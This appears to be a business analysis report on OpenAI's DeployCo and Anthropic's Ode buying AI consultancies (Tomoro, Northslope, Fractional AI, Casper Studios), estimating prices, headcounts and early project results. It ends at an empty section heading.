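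These descriptions come from Northslope's own publicity and name no clients. When the firm announced a closer partnership with Palantir in 2025, it promised to appear at a Palantir event with unnamed customers from healthcare, energy, manufacturing, financial services and national security. Outsiders can check much less about its work than about Tomoro's, because Virgin Atlantic and Tesco have both announced the products Tomoro worked on. But Northslope's projects sound closer to what DeployCo is selling, since they deal with a company's operations rather than its customer service.

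Northslope had focused almost entirely on Palantir. In the 2025 announcement it described itself as "Palantir-native", and Palantir made it the first member of a partner network called Vanguard: Elite. Ted Mabrey, Palantir's head of commercial business, said the firm's growth put it in a category of its own. Its investors also had Palantir connections. Northslope raised $22 million in a round led by Friends & Family Capital, founded by former Palantir finance chief Colin Anderson, and Goldcrest Capital, whose founder, Adam Ross, was Palantir's first independent board member. A Palantir co-founder also invested.

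In that funding announcement, Northslope predicted that companies in the AI age would run on Palantir's operating system plus Northslope's applications. The prediction did not include OpenAI's models. This makes Northslope a slightly odd purchase for DeployCo, which competes with Palantir to place engineers inside large companies.

Northslope may be able to work with both OpenAI and Palantir. Palantir's AIP lets customers choose models from several developers, including OpenAI, so Northslope could keep building on Palantir's platforms and bring OpenAI more business each time a customer picked its models. DeployCo's engineers will also need to work with whatever systems a customer has, and many large companies already keep their data in Foundry. But Palantir may not want to give its highest partner status to a firm that a competitor owns, and Northslope's customers may want to know whose products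 its engineers will now recommend. Axios's report on the deal did not address either issue.

### The Northslope agreement

Axios reported on 8 July 2026 that DeployCo had agreed to buy Northslope. OpenAI gave Axios the news as an exclusive but did not disclose the terms. The deal was subject to customary regulatory approvals. Axios did not name the regulators or give an expected closing date.

In the United States, the parties to a purchase above a certain size, generally $133.9 million in 2026, must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then usually wait 30 days before they close. The mention of "customary regulatory approvals" doesn't establish that Northslope cost at least that much, because the phrase is standard and the approvals could be needed in another country. The US filings are confidential.

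The UK could be one such country. Its National Security and Investment Act also covers foreign companies that are active in Britain, and defence is another of its listed sectors. Northslope has a London office and works for national security customers, so it may have had more reason to notify than Tomoro, depending on what that office does.

It is unclear whether the Northslope deal has closed. If the parties filed for US review soon after signing, an ordinary waiting period would have ended in August, and even a fairly slow review could have finished by early December. The lack of news is only weak evidence of a delay, because DeployCo is privately owned and does not have to announce a closing. The only publicity for the Tomoro closing seems to have been a line on a law firm's website. Until OpenAI, Northslope or an official filing confirms the closing, the Northslope deal is best described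 as agreed rather than completed.

### The three deals reported in May

On 5 May, Reuters described three purchases as advanced. Tomoro was almost certainly one of them, because OpenAI announced its agreement to buy the firm six days later. The identities of the other two are uncertain.

Northslope could easily have been the second of the three. A buyer in advanced talks in early May may well need until July to check the accounts, settle the price and sign. Northslope is also the kind of firm Reuters' sources had in mind, because its engineers already know how to work inside large companies. But no one has said when its talks with OpenAI began. If they began after the report, two of the three deals are unaccounted for instead of one.

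The talks may have failed, as they often do, over price, a problem in the accounts or a founder's decision to stay independent. Confidentiality agreements usually prevent both sides from discussing failed talks, so this could easily have gone unreported. The target might also have sold to another buyer. Anthropic's venture bought Fractional AI on 21 May, 16 days after the Reuters report, but there is no evidence that Fractional AI had been negotiating with OpenAI.

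DeployCo may also have signed or even completed a third purchase in private, since US law does not generally require a private buyer to announce one. However, OpenAI has publicised Tomoro and Northslope, and it has an obvious reason to do so, because customers learn that DeployCo has more engineers to offer. A secret deal would make most sense if the target were very small or its clients were sensitive. Talks could also still be under way, although seven months is a long time for a deal already at an advanced stage.

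OpenAI's purchases for its own products are a poor match for the engineering services and consulting firms that Reuters' sources described. The Ona deal came only about five weeks after the Reuters report, but Ona and Pierre both make developer tools.

The count of three could be wrong, since the sources were anonymous and people on different sides of a negotiation can disagree about when it becomes advanced. The sources were right about the $4 billion and the number of partners, which makes them fairly credible, but unlike the purchases, those facts were mostly settled by then. OpenAI may eventually have to disclose more if it sells shares to the public, because companies that do so must describe their significant acquisitions, though a small consultancy might not count as significant.

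## Anthropic's purchases: Fractional AI and Casper Studios

Anthropic's venture, rather than Anthropic itself, bought both firms. The venture did not yet have a name when it made its first purchase, Fractional AI, and built itself around Fractional's team. Three months later, by then called Ode, it bought Casper Studios, a smaller consultancy that sets up Claude for everyday office work.

### Fractional AI before the sale

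Chris Taylor, Eddie Siegel and Travis May founded Fractional AI in 2024. They had worked together at LiveRamp, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026). LiveRamp helps businesses link customer records from separate systems. Taylor was Fractional's chief executive and Siegel its chief technology officer.

Fractional AI, based in San Francisco, helped businesses work out where AI could be useful, chose the technology and built the system. Many of its customers had piloted generative AI and wanted to turn it into something their staff could use every day. The founders of Anthropic's venture named none of these customers when they announced the purchase, so outsiders have less evidence for judging Fractional than for judging Tomoro, whose airline and supermarket assistants are public.

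The buyers knew much more about Fractional, because they had been customers. In the announcement Blackstone (2026) published on 21 May, Rodney Zemmel, who leads the team that works with Blackstone's portfolio companies, said Fractional had done projects across the portfolio. Tarim Wasim, a partner at Hellman & Friedman, said it had also succeeded in his firm's portfolio. A buyer's praise on the day of a purchase is weak evidence by itself, but Blackstone had seen other consultancies and AI firms at work in its portfolio and still chose Fractional.

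The announcement came 17 days after Anthropic and its partners made the venture public. Buying a company usually takes longer than that, so they had probably picked Fractional before 4 May. If so, Fractional was among the firms that Reuters reported on 5 May were in talks with the venture, although Reuters did not name it.

### The end of the OpenAI partnership

Fractional had been an OpenAI partner for 11 months when Anthropic's venture bought it. Counting back from May 2026, the partnership began around June 2025. On the day the purchase was announced, Bloomberg reported that Fractional would end the partnership, citing people familiar with the terms. According to TNW, the partnership ended when the sale closed.

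None of these reports describes what the partnership involved. Developers often send customers to partner firms, or give them technical help and early notice of new products. It is also unclear who insisted on ending the partnership. Anthropic's side may have made this a condition of the purchase, since Bloomberg's sources knew the terms. But OpenAI had launched DeployCo ten days earlier and would have had little reason to keep helping a firm now owned by a direct competitor.

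A buyer can keep a services firm's staff and their knowledge if they are willing to stay, but it has much less control over the firm's relationships with other companies. Ode gained engineers with inside knowledge of OpenAI's products, but presumably lost any referrals or support that OpenAI had been providing. OpenAI lost a partner whose engineers had worked with it for almost a year.

The break probably mattered less to Fractional's existing customers. A business that uses OpenAI's models usually has its own contract with OpenAI or a cloud provider, as Virgin Atlantic did when it hired Tomoro, so a system Fractional had built on those models would have kept running. Those customers might still have worried about maintenance, because the people who understood their system now worked for a venture that prefers Claude. Neither Fractional nor Ode has publicly explained how it handled such cases.

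Fractional's experience suggests that Northslope's sale to DeployCo may also end its partnership with Palantir, although Palantir and OpenAI have more reason to keep working together than OpenAI and Anthropic did.

### How Fractional became Ode

The investors put Fractional's managers in charge of the venture. Taylor is chief executive and Siegel is chief technology officer, the same jobs they held at Fractional. Hellman & Friedman and the venture's other founders announced the appointments in the 15 July release that introduced the Ode name. They did not mention a role for May, Fractional's third founder. Zemmel sits on Ode's board.

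This arrangement saved the investors from recruiting a leadership team and then waiting for it to hire engineers. It also gave Fractional's staff a reason to stay, since they kept the bosses they had chosen to work for. The risk is that Taylor and Siegel had run a young boutique firm and now have to manage a much larger one. Taylor told TechCrunch that the main difficulty was keeping up quality during very fast growth, according to MarketScale's *Anthropic and Blackstone's $1.5B joint venture Ode bets enterprise AI value lives*.

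Ode's project teams consist of a few senior engineers, according to *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026). Ode had about 100 engineers at its launch, and a Blackstone executive compared them to special forces rather than an army. More than half had founded companies. Ode values this because founders are used to dealing with a whole problem, including the parts that are not engineering.

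The company is also selective about clients. Its ideal customer is a business whose chief executive ranks AI among the top one or two priorities, and Taylor told TechCrunch that a typical project is the most important change the client will make in the next two years. This selectiveness makes sense for a firm with few engineers, because connecting an AI system to several departments' records can require a decision that only the chief executive can make. Without the chief executive's support, an expensive team would spend weeks waiting for permission.

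An Anthropic spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic's in-house team would focus on strategic and "mission-aligned" projects and would not compete with Ode commercially. The boundary is vague, since a large customer could easily be both strategic for Anthropic and attractive to Ode.

Ode's reliance on senior people limits how fast it can grow. Several people involved in the venture told TechCrunch that demand for such engineers already exceeds supply. Siegel was less worried, arguing that starting a company has never been easier, so there will be plenty of former founders to hire. But that same ease may make founders harder to persuade to join someone else's company.

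### The Claude-first rule

Ode uses rival models only where Claude does not fit, a practice it calls "Claude-first". It also prefers Anthropic's other products, such as Claude Tag, which works inside the office chat program Slack.

Siegel told TechCrunch that the choice of model matters but is a small part of the work. Most of the effort goes into the system around the model: the connections to the client's data, the checks on the output and the steps for handing a difficult case to a person. If he is right, a client loses little when Ode starts with Claude, because a well-built system can switch to another model later. Engineers would still have to test the system again after the switch, since two models can respond differently to the same instructions.

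The rule is a change for Fractional. Before the sale, part of its job was to help clients choose the right technology, and its owners had no stake in Anthropic. Ode's engineers still give that advice, but they now work for a company that Anthropic partly owns and that carries its name. Clients may reasonably wonder how poorly Claude must suit their needs before Ode recommends something else.

Ode has not published a test for this or, as far as is known, an example of a project in which it chose a rival model. A client might want one because it already has a contract with another developer or because a cheaper model does the task equally well. MarketScale advises companies to settle the question of lock-in before they sign with a firm like Ode. A client could, for instance, ask its engineers to run two or three models on a sample of its own work and show the results.

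The private equity firms may restrain any bias Ode has towards Claude. Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman own many of Ode's clients and would suffer if Ode sold those companies an unsuitable system. But they also gain as part-owners of Ode, and Blackstone may soon have another interest in Anthropic's success. In August TNW reported that Blackstone and Apollo, another Ode investor, were discussing whether to help finance AI chips for Anthropic.

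### Casper Studios before the sale

Jay Singh, Casper's chief executive, co-founded the firm in 2022 after about six years at LinkedIn. He worked there on partnerships rather than engineering, Millward reported from Singh's LinkedIn profile. One partnership, with the identity company Clear, let LinkedIn's American members verify who they were. Singh wrote that Casper began "as a curiosity", a way to learn about AI and see what it could do for companies.

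By 2026 Casper was a consultancy with about a dozen technical staff. Its clients included Netflix, Pepsi, private equity firms and hedge funds, according to The State of AI, a news site that summarised The Information's report of the purchase. Casper also worked in healthcare. Netflix and Pepsi are far bigger than the clients Ode was set up to serve, such as the community banks and regional health systems Anthropic described when it announced the venture. The private equity firms and hedge funds more closely resemble Ode's investors.

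Millward lists two Casper products: a browser extension that summarises text and Yap AI, an app that turns spoken thoughts into podcasts. The State of AI therefore slightly overstates its point when it says Casper brought Ode no technology of its own. But neither product has much to do with Ode's business, and Ode did not present them as a reason for the purchase.

In June, two months before the sale, Casper announced that it had become a Select Services Partner in the Claude Partner Network, Anthropic's programme for firms that help customers use its products. It had no partnership with a competitor to end. Ode's managers already knew the firm from shared projects, including one for the software company Sphera.

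### Skills, connectors and context

Casper helps companies use Claude inside the software their staff already have. Ode used the terms "skills", "connectors" and "context" to describe this work, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Ode Acquires Casper Studios to Expand Corporate AI Deployments*. In Anthropic's products, these terms mean roughly the following.

- A skill is a set of written instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with reference files or small programs. Claude loads it when the task comes up.
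- A connector links Claude to another program, such as an email system or a sales database. Claude can then look things up there and, if the company allows it, make changes.
- Context is the information Claude has in front of it while it works on a request. It can include the company's policies, the names of its products and earlier messages in the conversation.

A retailer might want Claude to draft replies to customers who ask for refunds. A connector to the support software lets Claude read the customer's message and look up the order. Someone has also added the retailer's refund policy as context. A skill instructs Claude to check the date of purchase against the policy, draft a reply in the company's usual style and pass requests above a certain amount to a manager. An employee then reads the draft and sends it from the same support software as before.

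None of this requires a new application, and a consultant could set up a simple version in days. The difficult part is finding out how the staff really do the job, since the written policy may leave out exceptions that everyone in the department knows. Someone also has to decide how much access to allow, because a connector with overly broad permissions could expose records an employee has no right to see. A skill will also produce wrong answers if nobody updates it when the policy changes.

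Casper's work ties a client to Claude more closely than a custom system does, because it is done inside Anthropic's products. A client could take some of it elsewhere, since many connectors use a technical standard that Anthropic published and other AI developers have adopted. Written instructions are also easy to copy, though they may need rewriting for another model. But the Claude-first rule leaves little room for rival models in this part of Ode's business.

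### Why Ode wanted both kinds of work

Ode builds custom systems for a client's hardest problems, while Casper handles many smaller ones. Taylor said that chief executives have a "long tail of AI engineering needs", meaning jobs that are each too small for a major project but add up to a lot of work.

A firm like Ode would struggle with these jobs because each one saves too little to justify a custom system. In a hypothetical case, if a weekly report takes five hours of work by an employee who costs $60 an hour, automating it saves at most $15,600 a year. LogicGate's AI agent from Ode cost a few million dollars, and no company would pay for a custom system to automate one such report. It might well pay for a few days of a consultant's time, though. A company with 200 such tasks could save about $3 million a year, which would make the small jobs together as valuable as one large project.

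Each kind of work can also lead to the other. A client that has paid for one successful system will probably want AI in other departments. Before August, Ode would have had to use its scarce senior engineers for that or lose the work to another firm. Zemmel said few firms could take a company from a single custom build to AI across the whole business. Casper's consultants, who spend time with many departments, may also notice a problem that deserves a custom system.

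Ode also pointed out that both firms built their tools in the same setup of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so each could immediately use what the other had made. TNW treats this as the main argument for the purchase. A shared setup would make the teams easier to combine, but many firms use Claude Code, so it does little to explain why Ode chose Casper in particular. Their experience of working together is a better explanation.

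Taylor gave another reason when he told The Information that companies could meet many of their needs with "the tooling that Anthropic is building on top of their models". As Anthropic's products improve, some jobs that once required custom software will need only a skill and a connector. Ode's original business could lose that work, but owning Casper lets Ode keep it. The State of AI adds that a small senior team could then compete with a traditional consultancy, which relies on many junior staff and charges for their hours.

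The same trend could eventually hurt Casper. If Anthropic makes skills and connectors easy enough to set up, clients will do more of it themselves, and Claude can already help write the instructions. Consultants would still be useful for deciding what to automate and dealing with old or unusual software, but they might have less to do in each department.

### Anthropic's other partners

Both purchases brought Ode closer to competing with firms that already sell Anthropic's products. Two days before the Fractional announcement, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG signed an alliance that made it Anthropic's preferred partner for private equity, SiliconANGLE reported. Private equity firms also own Ode and supply about half its clients. KPMG can offer audit, tax and general consulting work that Ode does not, but the two could easily end up proposing AI projects to the same company.

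Casper's work overlaps with that of smaller partners. Trace3, a California technology services company owned by Apollo's funds, announced a partnership with Anthropic in August to help businesses adopt Claude. Apollo also has money in Ode. Millward notes that AI developers and software companies present their engineering arms as complementary to such partners, and there may be enough demand for this to be true now. But Casper went from being an ordinary member of the partner network in June to being part of Anthropic's venture by the end of August, and other members may wonder whether Anthropic will now send customers to Ode first.

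### Terms and closing

Ode and its investors have not disclosed what they paid for either firm or whether the sellers received cash, shares or both. Lowenstein Sandler, which represented Fractional, also said the terms were undisclosed. For the Casper deal, Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Ode with Anthropic on Acquisition of Casper Studios* (2026) and a notice by Casper's lawyers, Morrison Foerster, both list specialists in executive pay. This suggests that the two sides negotiated what Casper's managers would earn after the sale, which is normal when a firm's value lies in its people.

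Ode's announcement did not make clear whether Casper's staff would join it. Millward reports Taylor as saying that Singh and other members of Casper were joining, though this does not establish that all of the staff did. Taylor's statement is consistent with Singh's remark that Casper could do more for its clients by working with Ode's team.

The evidence that both deals closed is fairly strong. Ode's founders wrote in their July release that the venture had acquired Fractional in May 2026, and by July Fractional's team was already running the company. The exact closing date is uncertain, but neither the May announcement nor the press coverage mentioned any remaining conditions, whereas OpenAI had mentioned some for its Tomoro deal.

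PYMNTS, citing Ode's release of 20 August, reported that Ode "has acquired" Casper. Singh wrote on LinkedIn that "we're being acquired", which could mean that the sale was still in progress, but a founder announcing good news may not choose a tense carefully. The lists of lawyers support the release's wording. Neither Kirkland & Ellis nor Morrison Foerster named a competition specialist, whereas lawyers on both sides of the Tomoro deal advised on competition and foreign investment rules. Casper was very probably too small for an American buyer to have to notify the authorities, so the parties could have signed and closed on the same day.

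### Counting Ode's purchases

Casper was the second firm the venture bought, after Fractional, which it acquired eight weeks before launching under the name Ode in July. Press reports therefore count the Casper deal differently, though correctly. Hornstein's *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* calls it the venture's first acquisition since the launch, while TNW calls it the second consultancy since May. TNW's headline puts the two purchases within four months, but the announcements came just under three months apart.

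Casper remains Ode's latest known purchase. In October, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on plans for a European consultancy with the private equity firm Hg, which would be a new company rather than a purchase by Ode. Ode may well buy again, because The Information reported in November that AI developers and private equity firms were still working out how to hire enough engineers for their ventures.

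## What the deals cost and how many people they brought

Neither DeployCo nor Ode has disclosed what it paid for any of the four firms, and the press has not reported any prices. More is known about staff numbers, although only Tomoro's figure came from the buyer.

| Firm | Buyer | Announced | Status | Price | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomoro | DeployCo | 11 May 2026 | Probably closed by 26 August | Undisclosed | About 150 |
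| Fractional AI | Ode, before it had that name | 21 May 2026 | Closed | Undisclosed | 44 in November 2025, probably more by May |
| Northslope | DeployCo | 8 July 2026 | Agreed, closing unconfirmed | Undisclosed | 100 to 120, or slightly more |
| Casper Studios | Ode | 20 August 2026 | Closed | Undisclosed | About a dozen technical staff |

The Information tried to find out what Ode paid for Casper but could not, according to The State of AI.

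A price could still become public through company accounts. If DeployCo bought Tomoro through a British subsidiary, for example, that subsidiary's balance sheet would normally include the cost of the shares. But a new British company has up to 21 months to file its first accounts, so the figure might not appear until 2028.

### The $4 billion is not Tomoro's price

The $4 billion in OpenAI's announcement of the Tomoro purchase is the whole initial investment in the venture, DeployCo, not the price of Tomoro.

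Tomoro also cannot have cost $4 billion. That would be about $27 million for each of its 150 people. It would also have used up the fund on the first day, yet DeployCo agreed to buy Northslope two months later.

### An estimate based on staff numbers

A services firm's value lies mostly in its people, so its headcount gives a rough idea of what a buyer might pay. At an assumed $0.5 million to $2 million per person, Tomoro, with 150 people, would have cost $75 million to $300 million, or about 2% to 7.5% of DeployCo's $4 billion.

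Reported prices for similar firms would be a better basis than an assumption, but buyers of consultancies often don't disclose what they paid, as Accenture didn't when it bought Mudano. There are some clues for Northslope and Fractional, but they don't include a sale price for either firm.

Northslope raised $22 million in January 2026, six months before it agreed to the sale. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Goldcrest Capital Co‑Leads $22M Series A* describes the money as funding for growth, so it is not the price of the company. Northslope has not published the size of the investors' stake, but investors in a round of this kind usually take between a tenth and a quarter of the shares. If these investors did, they valued the company at $88 million to $220 million, or about $0.7 million to $1.8 million for each of its 120 employees. They would have had little reason to accept less in July, so the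 January valuation is a plausible minimum for the sale price.

The figures for Fractional are much lower and less reliable. GetLatka's *How Fractional AI CEO Chris Taylor grew Fractional AI to $4.8M revenue* puts the firm's valuation at $14.5 million and its staff at 44, or about $330,000 per person. The valuation is almost exactly three times the $4.8 million revenue, which suggests it came from a formula. Fractional had raised no outside money, so no investor had priced its shares.

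The revenue figure is doubtful too. It works out at about $109,000 per employee, which would hardly cover a senior engineer's salary in San Francisco. GetLatka mixes figures supplied by companies with its own estimates. If the real revenue was higher, the firm was probably worth more than $14.5 million, especially to buyers who needed a team straight away.

The return promised to DeployCo's investors, reportedly 17.5% a year, gives another way to test the assumed range. To cover it, an engineer acquired for $0.5 million would have to add $87,500 in annual profit, and one acquired for $2 million would have to add $350,000. If clients pay $2,500 a day for 200 billable days a year, an engineer brings in $500,000. Subtracting $300,000 for salary and overheads leaves a profit of $200,000, enough to cover the return on a price of about $1.1 million.

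On these assumptions, DeployCo could justify the lower half of the range from consulting fees alone. To justify $2 million per person, it would also need to expect other income, such as a share of revenue from the products its engineers build. OpenAI might also accept a higher price because the deals could increase its own income from the models.

At the same $0.5 million to $2 million per person, Northslope, with 120 people, would have cost $60 million to $240 million. The two DeployCo purchases together would then have cost $135 million to $540 million, or roughly 3% to 14% of the fund. Ode's two purchases, with 44 people at Fractional and 12 at Casper, would have cost $28 million to $112 million, or about 2% to 7.5% of Ode's $1.5 billion.

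These are estimates of scale, and the actual price of any one firm could fall outside them. A buyer also pays for contracts, software and cash in the bank, and firms of the same size can differ greatly in all three. Built In Singapore's *Northslope Company Growth, Stability & Outlook* quotes Barnaby Graff, who works on business operations and strategy at Northslope, as saying that its revenue grew sevenfold in 2025 and that it had worked with more than 40 customers. Some had grown from small first contracts into accounts worth several million dollars. If he is right, Northslope could have asked for more per person than a firm whose customers hired it once. But part of a price may depend on staff staying for several years, in which case the buyer pays less if they leave.

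### What the approval conditions reveal about size

The mention of "customary regulatory approvals" in the Northslope announcement is only weak evidence that the price exceeded $133.9 million, the usual US filing threshold for 2026. Lawyers often include such a condition before working out which approvals a deal needs, and companies repeat it in their announcements.

A purchase between $133.9 million and about $535 million may not need a US filing, because in that range the law also considers the size of the two companies. A target that does not manufacture anything generally meets the size test only if it has about $27 million in assets or $268 million in annual sales. Consultancies have few assets on their balance sheets because accountants do not count staff as assets. Northslope had raised $22 million in January and was spending it, so its assets could have been above or below $27 million.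 DeployCo might therefore have bought the firm for $300 million without having to make a US filing.

A filing would mean that the price exceeded $133.9 million, or about $1.1 million for each of 120 employees, which is in the upper part of the estimate. The authorities keep filings confidential, but if they agree to end the waiting period early, the Federal Trade Commission publishes the companies' names. A notice naming Northslope would confirm that the parties had filed, though it would not include the price.

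The conditions on the Tomoro deal are even less useful for estimating its price. US rules exempt most purchases of foreign companies with little American business, whatever the price. The British tests do not depend on price either, so the legal work there would have been much the same for a $50 million deal as for a $500 million one.

Ode's deals seem to have had no such conditions. The simplest explanation is that the firms were small. At $133.9 million each, Fractional, with 44 employees, would have cost about $3 million per employee, and Casper, with a dozen, about $11 million. Both figures are well above the assumed range. A deal can also be exempt because of the companies' size, so the lack of conditions is consistent with the low estimates but does not prove them.

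### Tomoro, Northslope and the engineers on loan

OpenAI counted approximately 150 "Forward Deployed Engineers and Deployment Specialists" at Tomoro. It did not say how many held each job or what a deployment specialist does, so the number of engineers is probably lower. Slaughter and May later gave the same number, but apparently took it from OpenAI's announcement, so its figure doesn't confirm that 150 people were still there when the deal closed.

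OpenAI has not said how many people Northslope would bring. Axios reported that the deal would expand DeployCo's total to "hundreds" of engineers. That figure covers all of DeployCo, which already expected about 150 people from Tomoro, so Northslope would need to add only about 50 to bring the total to 200.

Northslope's recruitment page on Built In Singapore gives a more precise figure. Graff said there that the firm had doubled in size to more than 120 people, more than 100 of them FDEs. The page's heading lists 100 employees in total, but it may be older. Graff had reason to make the firm sound successful to job applicants, but new employees could easily check a headcount. The best available estimate is therefore about 120 people, around 100 of them engineers. Added to Tomoro's 150, that gives DeployCo about 270 people from its purchases, which agrees with Axios.

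赵 reported that members of OpenAI's in-house FDE team would also join DeployCo temporarily to help it grow, but did not give a number. Arnaud Fournier, DeployCo's chief technology officer, previously led the in-house team, which had more than 100 members. OpenAI still runs that team for its own customers, so it is unlikely to have lent DeployCo most of it. If it lent a fifth, DeployCo would have gained about 20 engineers.

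These engineers should not count towards the staff DeployCo gained by buying firms, because they already worked for OpenAI and most will presumably go back. In the meantime, they may be particularly useful at Northslope, whose staff know Palantir's software better than OpenAI's. DeployCo has probably also recruited people directly, but it has not published how many.

DeployCo has acquired about 250 to 270 people if the Northslope deal has closed, assuming few have left, and about 150 if it has not.

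### Fractional, Casper and Ode's other staff

Ode had about 100 engineers when it launched in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation*. TNW later said this was before the Casper purchase. Not all of the engineers came with Fractional, because Anthropic supplied some and Ode was also hiring, as Hellman & Friedman and the other founders said in July.

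The closest available headcount for Fractional is GetLatka's 44, from November 2025, six months before the sale. Built In Colorado's *Fractional AI* lists only 17 employees but gives no date. That profile may date from when the firm was much younger, since business directories often update their figures slowly.

Fractional almost certainly grew between November and May. If it started from nothing at the beginning of 2024, it added about two people a month to reach 44 by November. At that rate it would have had about 56 by the sale. A range of 44 to 60 is reasonable, but it depends on a weak source and on steady growth.

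The other 40 to 56 of Ode's 100 engineers must have come from Anthropic or been newly recruited, but Ode has not published the split. Eight weeks is a short time to hire 40 or more senior engineers when competitors also want them, so either Anthropic supplied a large share or Fractional was bigger in May than the range suggests. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's engineers now work for Ode or are on loan, as some of OpenAI's are at DeployCo.

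Casper added far fewer people, about a dozen technical consultants, according to Hornstein's report for The Information, which The State of AI summarised. The State of AI later calls them "twelve engineers", which is more precise than "about a dozen" and may misdescribe some of them, since the summary also mentions designers. Ode has not confirmed any number. Casper may have had other employees, such as sales or office staff, whom the figure does not include.

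If all the technical staff moved to Ode, it would have had about 112 engineers by the end of August. The State of AI put Ode's staff at more than 100 people, which is consistent with that estimate but does not confirm that they all moved.

Ode has gained roughly 50 to 70 people through its purchases, depending on how much Fractional had grown and how many people came from Casper. That is probably between half and two-thirds of its engineers. The State of AI describes Ode as buying a dozen engineers at a time, which is accurate for Casper but not for Fractional, which brought in most of the team.

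### How the totals compare with the May report

In May, Reuters' sources said OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to bring in hundreds of engineers and consultants through their ventures. The four purchases brought in about 300 to 340 people, which fits that description. Without Northslope, the total would be about 200 to 220, barely enough to count as hundreds. Ode's purchases alone fall well short, but the sources did not say how many people each venture wanted.

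The same sources expected the ventures to spend most of their money on buying services firms, but as far as outsiders can tell, they haven't. DeployCo would have to spend more than $2 billion. At $0.5 million to $2 million per person, $2 billion would buy firms with a total of 1,000 to 4,000 people. DeployCo has agreed to buy firms with about 270. Unless it paid far more than the estimates here, it still has most of its money and would need to buy many more firms, or some much larger ones, to spend as much as the sources expected.

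The current teams are also small compared with the number of possible customers. Northslope's engineers work in groups of two or three, and OpenAI usually assigns one to five FDEs to a customer. With three people on each project, 270 people could serve about 90 customers at once if they all did client work. That is fewer than one in 20 of the more than 2,000 businesses that DeployCo's partners sponsor. On the same basis, Ode's 112 engineers could serve about 37 customers, which is close to the several dozen companies it reportedly works with.

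## What the purchases have achieved so far

The purchases have given DeployCo and Ode more engineers, but there is little public evidence of what those engineers have achieved. DeployCo is not known to have published measured results for any of its own customers. Ode has figures for two customers, LogicGate and Sphera, but the figures lack details that outsiders would need to judge them. The clearest result so far, an improvement in a credit-risk tool at the Spanish bank BBVA, came from OpenAI's in-house team.

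### How a project runs

OpenAI has outlined a typical DeployCo project, from diagnostic to daily use. As an example, suppose the customer is a wholesaler whose staff check thousands of supplier invoices against orders each month.

1. In the diagnostic, engineers watch how the staff work and look for tasks where AI could save the most time or money. They might find that most invoices match at once and that staff spend their days on the few that don't.
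2. The wholesaler's managers and the engineers choose where to start. Invoice checking would be a sensible choice, because it happens often and staff can tell whether an answer is right.
3. The engineers design and build the system. They connect a model to the order records and accounting software, and limit what it can do, for example by sending large payments to a manager.
4. They test the system on old invoices that staff have already settled, then on new ones while staff still check everything.
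5. Staff begin to use the system in their daily work. Someone has to watch for errors and repeat the tests when the model or the wholesaler's software changes.

OpenAI expected Tomoro's team to help customers move faster from choosing a use for AI to running a finished system, so most of the team's engineers would presumably work on the third and fourth steps. Northslope's engineers would probably do similar work, since Axios described them as an addition to DeployCo's pool of FDEs. At Ode, Fractional's former staff can run a whole project, while Casper's can set up Claude for smaller jobs in other departments.

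The diagnostic is also the time to measure how the work goes without AI. If nobody records how long an invoice takes or how often staff get one wrong, the wholesaler can't tell later how much the system has helped. Most of the published results lack this kind of baseline.

### BBVA's credit-risk tool

赵 reported that the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, which means its error rate fell by more than half, from over 40% to 20%.

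This is a large improvement, but one answer in five was still wrong. A bank could not leave lending decisions to such a tool, and if an analyst needs almost as long to check an answer as to produce one, the tool saves little time. All errors also count equally in the percentage, although lending to a company that can't repay costs far more than asking a sound borrower for an extra document. No figure has been published for how often BBVA's own analysts are right on the same cases.

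It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the engineer's design, since developers release better models every few months and a newer one may have accounted for part of it. BBVA is also an investor in DeployCo, as American Banker's *What BBVA and Goldman Sachs get from their new bet on OpenAI* noted. The case is reasonable evidence that a visiting engineer can help a stuck team, but not evidence about the purchases.

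In a separate account of its work with BBVA, OpenAI reported efficiency gains of "up to 80%" in selected workflows and about three hours saved per employee each week. Those gains came from the bank's use of ChatGPT Enterprise, which it has given to 100,000 employees, and are unrelated to the 80% figure for the credit-risk tool's accuracy.

### DeployCo's first customers

DeployCo was still choosing its first customers in late July, so its earliest projects may be only a few months old. By August it had begun work for Conservice, a utility-bill company owned by TPG, but neither DeployCo nor Conservice is known to have published results. The lack of figures is not a sign of failure, because the projects are new and OpenAI's own forward-deployed engineering (FDE) projects can last for years.

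OpenAI advertises results from its Enterprise Frontier Program, in which DeployCo's engineers work with customers' staff to design and govern AI systems. OpenAI lists achievements in energy, manufacturing, life sciences, banking and communications, but does not name the customers. In the manufacturing example, a company simulated where to make its products and how much capacity to build, to optimise more than $1 billion of capital spending. The $1 billion is what the company planned to spend, not what it saved.

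It is unclear whether DeployCo's engineers worked on any of these projects, and some may have begun before DeployCo existed. OpenAI promises customers a "unified experience" whether they work with OpenAI, DeployCo or both, which makes DeployCo's own contribution hard to identify. Tomoro built its assistants for Virgin Atlantic and Tesco before the sale, so they don't show what the purchase has achieved.

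### Ode's work for LogicGate and Sphera

An agent that Ode built has cut the time it takes to set up LogicGate's risk and compliance software for a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer, according to Le Fil IA. Ode and LogicGate said in a joint announcement on Business Wire that they wanted customers to benefit from the software sooner and LogicGate's setup team to get more done.

The value of saving 30 days is hard to estimate. If a new customer pays $120,000 a year once the software is ready, finishing 30 days early brings LogicGate about $10,000. LogicGate would need about 300 such customers to recover a $3 million fee from earlier payments alone. It may also save on staff, and it owns the agent and can sell it to other companies, which could be worth more than the time saved.

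No one has published the number of customers behind the 90-day figure. The figure appeared before the agent's public launch, which was due at the end of November, so the result probably comes from limited early use. Simpler customers also take less time to set up, so a few of them could make the agent look better than it is.

Ode reports a figure of 70% for one tool at Sphera, apparently a reduction in cost. It has not published the original cost, so nobody outside the project can tell how large the saving was or whether it justified Ode's fee.

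These two cases are still better evidence of what the purchases have achieved than BBVA's, because Fractional's founders run Ode and Fractional's engineers make up much of the team. But Anthropic's engineers also work there and may deserve part of the credit.

### Too few engineers

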